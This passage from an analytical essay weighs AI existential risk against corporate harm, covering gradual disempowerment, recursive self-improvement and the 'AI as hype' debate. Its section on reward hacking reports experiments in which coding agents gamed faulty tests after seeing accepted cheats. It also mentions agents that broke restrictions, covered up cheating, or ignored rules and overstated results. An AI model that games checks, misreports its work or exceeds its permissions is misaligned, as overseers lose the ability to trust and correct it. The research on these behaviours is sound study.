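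(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If the person giving the warning is only projecting, he has the same 80 percent chance of giving it whether or not the danger is real, so the probability of danger stays at the original 10 percent. Chiang's explanation could therefore make the warning worthless as evidence, but he would need an argument about AI to lower the probability below 10 percent.

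The explanation also covers only some of the people who were worried. Alexander traces the theory to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. His post links to an argument that AI is dangerous but makes almost none itself. It answers the charge of projection well, but on its own it gives readers little reason to agree with Musk.

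### Where a company and an AI would differ

If the differences between corporations and AI are large, the resemblance is a poor guide to the size of the danger. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI safety, lists many of these differences. It compares real companies with a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, so the list describes what such a system could do if someone built it.

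Companies are made of people, which limits how well they can think. Bostrom distinguishes superhumanly fast minds, superhumanly good minds, and groups that are superhuman because they combine many minds. Companies come closest to the last, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. Boeing can design a better airliner than any single engineer because the work divides into parts. Strategy is much harder to divide. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against an online team from around the world, even though its members discussed their moves with each other.

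Miles has a simple model of this. Suppose that the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that a company asks n people and uses the best idea. The expected quality of that idea is:

| People asked | Quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | About 228 |

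(Miles gives lower figures for large teams, such as 135 for a thousand people, which don't fit his stated standard deviation but level off in the same way.) Going from one person to a thousand raises the best idea's score by 65 points, and asking everyone else alive adds only about 63 more. In this model, a machine whose ordinary ideas scored 250 would beat all of humanity.

The model overstates companies' abilities by assuming that managers recognise the best idea when they see it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move largely won the game. A committee of Go players would probably have rejected it. The model also understates companies' abilities, because it covers only single insights. Engineers build on each other's work for decades and can end up with things that no one could have thought of alone.

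Speed is a clearer difference. A company can do an enormous amount of work by having thousands of people work at once, but it can't react faster than the people who make its decisions. Miles thinks this is a big part of why governments can control companies at all. Software might do as much work as a large company and also react in seconds.

Software is also easier to copy. A firm that wants twice as many engineers has to find them, train them and get them to cooperate, whereas anyone with enough computers can run a second copy of an AI system. According to Arbital, copies of a superintelligence could cooperate perfectly. That may be too strong, because copies with different instructions could interfere with each other, but they would probably have fewer conflicts than employees do.

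Internal disagreement limits what companies attempt. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to a plan that would kill them and their families. This safeguard protects humanity from extinction much better than it protected DuPont's neighbours, who were strangers to most of the executives and fell ill years later. Critics are therefore right that companies do terrible harm even with this safeguard, but an AI that pursued the wrong goal might not have it at all.

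The law can also punish the people inside a company. An executive may refuse to commit a profitable crime because the company would keep most of the profit while the executive went to prison. A court cannot imprison an AI, so it would have to punish the owner or order the owner to switch the AI off, and both depend on the owner still controlling it.

Companies also depend on workers, customers and suppliers, all of whom can leave, and they operate among rivals and governments at least as strong as they are. A sufficiently capable AI might not need workers, customers or suppliers. A company that owned enough AI might not need them either, which would make it harder to compare companies and AI as separate things.

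### How AI could remove the need for people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI plots against them and each system does roughly what its owner asked. The danger comes from the institutions that use the systems. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without people.

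Their argument starts with the economy. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 percent of GDP. Firms produce coffee and houses because people want them and have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Its managers may dislike replacing people and still do it. Wages then shrink, and more of what the economy produces goes to the owners of AI, or to building more AI.

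The same thing happens to governments. Suppose a country has a yearly income of 100, of which workers earn 60, and taxes all income at 25 percent. The government collects 25, of which 15 comes from workers. AI then triples the country's income to 300 while wages fall to 15. The government now collects 75, and the share that comes from workers has fallen from 60 percent to 5 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to *rentier states*, which get their revenue from oil or other resources and so can take less notice of their citizens. Governments have also needed people to serve as officials, police and soldiers, some of whom refuse orders. AI could take over much of this work. It would also make protests easier to predict and prevent. People could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to make a government respect the result.

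Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to die out, because they needed living people to spread them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and increasingly wrote for each other, harmful ideas could keep spreading without those people.

These changes would reinforce each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that let it replace more. Taxing the company and giving everyone an income would help, but it would also make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

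In this account, corporate power and AI risk are parts of one process, which matters for the dispute about priorities. A firm with few human workers or customers has little business to lose by mistreating people, and a government that depends on that firm's taxes has less reason to catch or punish it. AI would therefore weaken every restraint on profitable harm at once, even if the firm's owners became no greedier. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues take the older worry about companies seriously. They cite a 2021 paper by Leggett, who argues that corporations already work against human welfare where regulation is weak.

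### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson replies that losing wages is not the same as losing power, because people would own the AI systems and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, people could tax it heavily. Even if a small group of owners ended up with nearly everything, those owners would be human.

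David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered this objection in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and later became figureheads. He thinks owners who don't understand or run the machine economy might lose out in the same way, especially once land or energy becomes scarce and feeding people begins to look wasteful.

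These examples show that ownership can be a weak protection, but not that power can pass out of human hands, because the aristocrats lost power to other people. Some kings also lost their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep a small share forever. He still estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, which seems too high given such a large gap in his argument.

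Davidson's other main objection is that the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies would be warned before they lost control. If their AI systems were honest and followed instructions, those systems would tell them what was coming, and they would have strong reason to make a deal with each other. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. Duvenaud replies that people often see a disaster coming and fail to coordinate, as they have with world wars. That is true, but a deal among a few dozen people with excellent advice should be easier than most.

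Davidson seems to have the stronger argument on this point, but the scenario he describes would not reassure a critic of corporations. A world in which a few owners control everything and need nobody else is close to what Chiang fears. It would also count as an existential risk if everyone outside that group permanently lost control. The objection changes who ends up in charge, but corporate power and AI are still linked.

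Need may also not be the only reason governments treat people well. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But pensioners vote in large numbers and have children who work, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, but they don't show how long those institutions would last if almost nobody's work were needed.

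Finally, Davidson points out that a gradual problem gives people time to respond with AI's help, so he would leave most of the work until later. Kulveit and colleagues expect the response to get harder, because every limit on AI costs money and gives companies a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind its rivals. Britain took decades to turn against smoking, even though voters still had plenty of power over their government. Waiting is reasonable for problems that nobody understands yet, but it is riskier for rules on lobbying, taxation and the use of AI in policing, because those will be easiest to win while employers and governments still need people.

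Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and measuring how much of the economy AI systems control. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Several of these measures would also restrain ordinary corporate harm, so people who disagree about which danger is worse could all support them. The measures would do much less against an AI that suddenly escaped its owner's control, which is a technical problem as well as a political one.

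## Whether AI differs in kind from earlier technologies

Gradual disempowerment is much more worrying if it happens quickly. If AI replaces most workers over fifty years, voters and governments can change taxes and laws along the way, as they did when machines replaced most farm labour, but they may not manage it in five. On Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology view, AI will spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies, so there will be time to adapt. Their opponents think some features of AI make the comparison misleading.

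### Why adoption might set the pace

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *invention* (developing new AI methods, such as language models) from *innovation* (developing products that use them) and *adoption* (deciding to use a product). The full effects arrive only with *diffusion*, when organisations change their procedures and governments change their laws to suit the technology. For example, factories gained rather little from electricity until their owners redesigned them, which took decades.

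Suppose a medical AI takes two years to develop, and hospitals then need ten years to test it, retrain their staff and settle who is liable for its mistakes. If developers become twice as fast, patients wait eleven years instead of twelve.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that developers also depend on the later stages for feedback. Better software let self-driving cars handle more roads, which produced better data, which improved the software. Each round was slow because crashes kill people, and the whole process took over twenty years. Because losing a chess game harms no one, the program AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, and it mastered chess in about four hours.

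AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, quotes much of the essay's evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Because of this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly for work where mistakes are serious.

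However, safety concerns slow adoption only if the organization adopting the AI bears the consequences of its mistakes. A hospital that misses sepsis can expect lawsuits, but an insurer that wrongly stops a patient's care often keeps the money it saved, so it has less reason to delay using AI. Adoption could therefore be fastest where AI is most likely to increase corporate harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of AI without needing scientific breakthroughs. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that this claim is largely separate from their economic argument, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. The economic argument seems stronger because it does not require AI to stop improving.

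### What changed by November 2026

In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build a better one still. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in 2025. Their guide explains that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulations or the time a drug trial takes. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

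By November 2026 the subject had become a priority for Kapoor and colleagues, who listed measuring progress towards it first among the research plans of their new nonprofit, STABL. They still expect people and institutions to set the pace, but they put more weight on reforming those institutions. For example, if slow clinical trials would delay an AI-designed cure, they want to know how to speed up the trials. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's failures instead of relying mainly on well-behaved models.

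Narayanan goes further in a Substack note. He thinks human oversight can cope with AI doing more and more tasks, but that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself with no people involved, could break the balance. He calls this loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. This is a significant concession, because he accepts that one possible kind of AI might need rules that other technologies don't.

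### The reply from the AI 2027 team

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in the same month as the original *AI as Normal Technology* essay. Its team expects AI to transform the world within a decade and progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two sides wrote together.

AI Futures Project's main objection is that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two studies probably used different questions, and neither shows how often the doctors acted on the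 answer.

The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it, so hospitals' caution would not stop AI from speeding up AI research inside those companies. This is a good reply to the claim that adoption always determines how quickly a technology has its effects. Armed forces are a more mixed example, because Project Maven took almost nine years to become a permanent programme, but the Pentagon came to depend on Claude much faster.

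The team also doubts that AI must always learn as slowly as self-driving cars did, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. This shows that faster learning is possible, but not that anyone knows how to build a machine that can do it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new methods to learn from so few examples.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, more basically, that intelligence isn't a single quantity and superintelligence is therefore an incoherent idea. The team replies with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake could be called bigger or smaller than a person, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than its pilot. The joke is a good reply to the claim of incoherence, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build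 a superintelligence.

### Acting towards goals

One reason people think AI is special is that agents can work towards a goal without a person directing each step.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, denies that this is real agency. He argues that AI systems have no intentions of their own, and that saying they "decide" things draws attention away from the companies that build and use them. He is right that a company should not escape responsibility by blaming its software. But a system can outperform people without having intentions in his sense, as chess programs do.

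A better question is how well agents pursue the goals they are given. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI usage for each, plus computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. But they ignored explicit rules about page limits and how long to spend exploring, left more than half of their budget unspent, and gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

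These agents did far more unsupervised work than any earlier tool could, but were not very good at sticking to a plan. So far this looks like a large difference of degree from older automation.

### Intellectual work of many kinds

Earlier machines mostly replaced physical labor or did one kind of calculation. AI is said to differ because a single system can do many kinds of intellectual work. Rehak disagrees, and classes even large language models as tools for one specific domain. Bender objects to the term "AI", but that objection does not apply to a particular model that does many different things.

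Claude is such a model. It writes most of Anthropic's code, it helped the Pentagon plan air strikes, and in November 2026 it and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A month earlier, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of about three hours of computing per question.

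In December 2025 the writer Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program", a view that Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* found in several left-wing magazines. Language models do produce text a word or so at a time, but mathematicians also write proofs one symbol at a time, and we can infer very little from this about which proofs either can find.

Falling prices make this breadth more important, because a firm can use AI for work that was never worth paying a person to do. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. At that rate, a $100 task would cost about $7.70 a year later and 59 cents a year after that. The price of getting a whole job done has probably fallen more slowly, because a benchmark score is not the same as useful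 work.

Mathematics may also make AI look more capable than it is, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the people who had written the original papers graded the agents' attempts as they would for a leading conference. They gave one attempt 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

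Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, though a repeat of one project with an OpenAI model had similar results. The results fit Kapoor and colleagues' belief that there is a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

Still, a system that proves famous theorems, writes software and helps plan a war can do a wider range of tasks than any earlier machine that worked without a person supplying the ideas. Of the reasons for calling AI different in kind, this breadth has gained the most support in the past year.

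### Speeding up its own development

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and early steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them, so such feedback loops are not new. AI would be different if its loop became strong enough to sustain itself, or ran without people.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's share of a leading laboratory's work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they could have without it.

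Progress in the models themselves seems to have sped up less. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI help with coding caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eight times the code and four times the output accompanied about twice the progress, though these measures aren't strictly comparable. METR's estimate is hard to check because Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

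Whether this could run away depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI helps researchers enough to produce a further r percent, which produces a further r² percent, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large, so the process dies out after doubling the original improvement. It sustains itself only if r is at least 1. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple model, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 1 percent improvement ends up as 1.11 to 1.25 percent.

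Naam's estimate can be consistent with METR's, because AI could have made researchers much faster than they were without it, while each new model adds only a little more. But Naam says better data is needed, and r could change as AI takes over more of the work.

Programmers' experience so far favours caution about an explosion. Narayanan notes that many people expected software production to take off once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain the bottleneck for work that is hard to specify as a task. Anthropic's chart of how much work it has automated still showed zero at the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task.

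There is some evidence on the other side. In one Anthropic project, two researchers spent about a week on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and made modest progress, while AI agents nearly solved the problem in a combined 800 hours. The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as the people. The task was also checkable again, because a program scored the agents' results. Still, a laboratory might make a lot of progress on checkable tasks alone.

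Researchers disagree less than the public argument suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, put it at around 20 percent, which is still high enough to prepare for.

### Aims that nobody can fully specify or inspect

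Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they can't learn a system's aims by reading its code. They have to test the system and hope it behaves the same way in use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that a small change in an agent's surroundings can make such tests badly misleading.

*Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were not allowed to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and they were supposed to stop and explain why if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code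 that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record and a sentence saying that code which passes is accepted | 33% |
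| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

Testing this model alone would suggest that it usually obeys the rule. But with the same rule in its instructions, it cheated almost every time after a teammate had got away with cheating. When the teammate's cheat was rejected, fewer agents cheated, but a third still did, perhaps because they had seen a method that worked in the record.

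The habit carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32 percent if the first problem's record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also put one cheater into networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

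Warnings worked best before the system had approved a cheat. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and two after a second warning. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that training can prevent the problem, at least in this setting. However, Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

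The experiments have limits. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Nothing the agents did resembled a plan to seize power. But AI agents have also got past their developers' restrictions outside such experiments, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

Opacity alone does not make AI unusual, since doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work. Unlike a drug, though, an AI system may change its behaviour because another system got past oversight. People also behave like this, and Vaid borrows the explanation from research on how people follow a group's example. Such behaviour is an old problem in managing staff but a rare one in engineering.

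Researchers can inspect a model's aims to some extent. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model. Its scale ran from 0, for working alone, to 1, for being told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is weak evidence of how the model interpreted the label, not a reliable measure of its aims.

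### How an older sceptical case has held up

El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the case for existential risk had no evidence. He said that no AI had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. This is still true of fully autonomous self-improvement, but some of his supporting arguments have weakened since, and others were weak from the start.

He argued that returns were diminishing, because annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. The fall in costs and METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed are both evidence against diminishing returns.

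A more serious problem is that his chart of AI progress, which shows a smooth line with no sign of self-improvement, could not have shown any. He took the growth in computing power and used a formula to predict performance from it, so the line would have looked the same even if AI had been inventing better training methods.

El Louadi also said that people, not models, had made every major breakthrough in AI design. The mathematical results don't directly refute this, since a proof is not a new design for an AI system. But they make it harder to believe that models can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

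He was partly right about misalignment. He saw models' habit of flattering their users as a sign that they defer too much, which one would hardly expect of a ruthless machine. Vaid's agents seemed deferential too, as they often justified copying a cheat by saying the system had accepted it. But they broke an explicit rule by deferring to the wrong signal, so deference is not much of a safeguard.

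His broadest argument was that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us doubt that one is coming. For most of those years, computers could not write a useful program, so their failure to improve themselves is weak evidence against a future explosion. Nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before December 1942 either, but physicists expected one because they could measure how many new reactions each reaction set off. AI researchers don't yet have an equally good measurement of r.

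### Different in kind and more important

Even if AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, it does not follow that AI deserves more attention than corporate harm. Nuclear power differs in kind from coal. A reactor runs on a chain reaction and leaves waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and governments have special licences and inspectors for it. Yet coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear power. Cigarettes are simple products, and they kill millions of people every year.

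A difference in kind can still affect how early governments need to act. Synthetic biology, the design of new or altered organisms, has killed very few people compared with ordinary pollution. But an engineered microbe could multiply after leaving the laboratory, whereas a chemical spill gets weaker as it spreads. Laboratories have good reason to contain such microbes before anyone has died, because containing them afterwards might be impossible.

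The same reasoning supports special rules for AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement, or that copy faults from one another faster than anyone can correct them. It does not justify exempting an insurer's prediction program from ordinary insurance law. A regulator does not need to decide whether superintelligence is possible before checking how many patients the program wrongly cut off.

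## Whether companies present AI as exceptional to make money

Investors and customers will usually pay more for something that seems fundamentally unlike anything else on the market. AI companies therefore have a financial reason to call their technology uniquely powerful, whether or not it is. Many critics think this also explains why these companies warn that AI might kill everyone.

### Five ways the claim could pay

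Critics often call the warnings "hype" without explaining how the warnings would make companies money. There are at least five possible ways, and each would produce different evidence.

| How the claim could pay | What companies should then do |
|---|---|
| Advertising: customers assume that a dangerous product is a powerful one | Warn most around product launches, about abilities that customers want |
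| Investment: investors want a share of something that could transform the world | Warn most when they need money, and less when it is easy to raise |
| Burdening rivals: safety rules cost smaller competitors more | Support rules with high fixed costs and few exemptions for small firms |
| Diverting attention: extinction takes the place of pollution or copyright in public debate | Warn about distant dangers while fighting rules on present ones |
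| Exemptions: governments excuse AI companies from ordinary laws | Attach requests for specific legal relief to their warnings |

These motives partly conflict. A company that wants strict rules for its rivals risks facing them itself, which could put investors off. An honest company that feared its own product would also do some of these things, such as supporting safety laws. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company gave a warning that cost it money or chose not to give one that would have been profitable.

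### The critics' case

Companies that sell dangerous products usually play down the danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. The nuclear industry has also always minimised the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril, who works for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives found a better method in talking about dangers so large that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed.

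The contrast with tobacco doesn't clearly support his conclusion, because if exaggerating a product's danger were good for business, some cigarette or nuclear company would presumably have tried it. The European example is also weaker than it looks. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulated present uses such as hiring software and added duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission's main proposal to weaken the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

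Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* traces the word to an essay in which he told critics of technology that they were doing it wrong. For example, someone who condemns an app for controlling its users' minds believes the company's advertising but disapproves of what it describes. The term also fits some critics of corporations, such as Ted Chiang, whose fear of "A.I.-supercharged corporations" makes sense only if AI works very well.

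Richard Seymour's article in Jacobin applies the idea to people inside the industry. He accepts that they are sincere, but he thinks their belief that AI is dangerous is useful to their employers. If AI is this dangerous, careful people should build it before careless people do, so the danger becomes a reason to invest.

Seymour also argues that the companies exaggerate what AI can do, but his examples are poor. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, he says the agents that broke into Hugging Face only did what OpenAI had set them up to do. But Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which also doubts that AI systems have wills of their own, describes agents that violated their instructions and covered up their cheating. Seymour's other example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about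 the equations of fluid flow. He says OpenAI worked from the results of two mathematicians, which OpenAI denies. A computer has checked the proof, so the dispute is about credit and doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated the result.

Some critics focus on who hears the warnings. Marx argues that stories about rogue agents generate press coverage and impress investors. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender as saying that the companies are telling people to look away from environmental destruction and exploited workers.

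The media scholar Serazio (2026) makes a more careful version of the advertising argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. A warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because a machine that could end civilisation sounds capable of doing office work. This is psychologically plausible, though a sensible customer would prefer a product that couldn't do such harm.

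Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, compare the alarm about AI with a *moral panic*, in which public outrage far exceeds the real harm. In a typical moral panic, respectable authorities condemn a marginal group, but here AI companies raise the alarm about their own product while asking for capital, subsidised power supplies and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does. This account connects the warnings to the exemptions better than most critics do. However, a company could justify all these requests by citing China alone, and warning of human extinction might make an official less willing to approve a data centre.

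### Mythos and the restricted release

The best case for the advertising theory is probably Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Anthropic said Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that releasing it widely would be too dangerous. It gave access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and started Project Glasswing to help technology firms fix their software first. A slick video accompanied the news. Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's main rival, called this "fear-based marketing".

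Altman's own company had done something similar. In 2019 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-2 because it might be dangerous, later released it anyway, and nothing terrible happened. The publicity made people more curious about OpenAI. (Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was working at OpenAI at the time.)

The advertising theory fits Mythos much better than it fits warnings about extinction, because Mythos's dangerous ability, finding flaws in software, is also what companies would pay for to secure their own. But the flaws it found were real, including previously unknown ones in several operating systems, and releasing the model before they were fixed could have helped criminals. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the vetted group. An honest company with a model like this might not have made the video, but it would probably have restricted access too.

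The warnings also carried a risk that advertisements normally don't, because the government might believe them and act. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis by Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. The government may have had reasons unrelated to anything Anthropic had said. Still, a company that advertises its products by calling them dangerous has to expect restrictions like this.

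### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

His evidence about outside experts is good but imperfect. He cites a 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023. But Hinton resigned so that he could speak more freely, and Google's interests don't explain what he has said since.

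The survey does not compare academics with company employees, so it can't show that the two groups are equally worried. People outside the companies can also have interests of their own. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* notes that think tanks concerned with AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley. Still, Alexander has enough evidence to answer Luccioni and LaCroix, who name chief executives, chief scientists and investors as the main promoters of the alarm. The page *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that MIRI was warning about smarter-than-human AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and even told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI was a foolish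 idea.

### Jacob Coxon and others who resigned

Alexander puts a lot of weight on people who gave up money to speak. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. O'Connell (2026) reports in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that Coxon put the chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade at about 10 percent, and that Amodei publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10 percent for the next decade.

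Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Employees who leave a start-up usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest, so Coxon may have given up that much and still had a financial stake in Anthropic's success. Daniel Kokotajlo is a clearer example, because when he left OpenAI in 2024 he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

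These sacrifices are strong evidence that Coxon and Kokotajlo are sincere, but much weaker evidence that their former employers are. Amodei lost nothing obvious by agreeing with Coxon, and Anthropic got a week of headlines about how powerful its technology might be. Prospect finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a worldwide debate when famous scientists had been saying the same thing for years. One explanation is that people were already uneasy and his posts came at the right moment.

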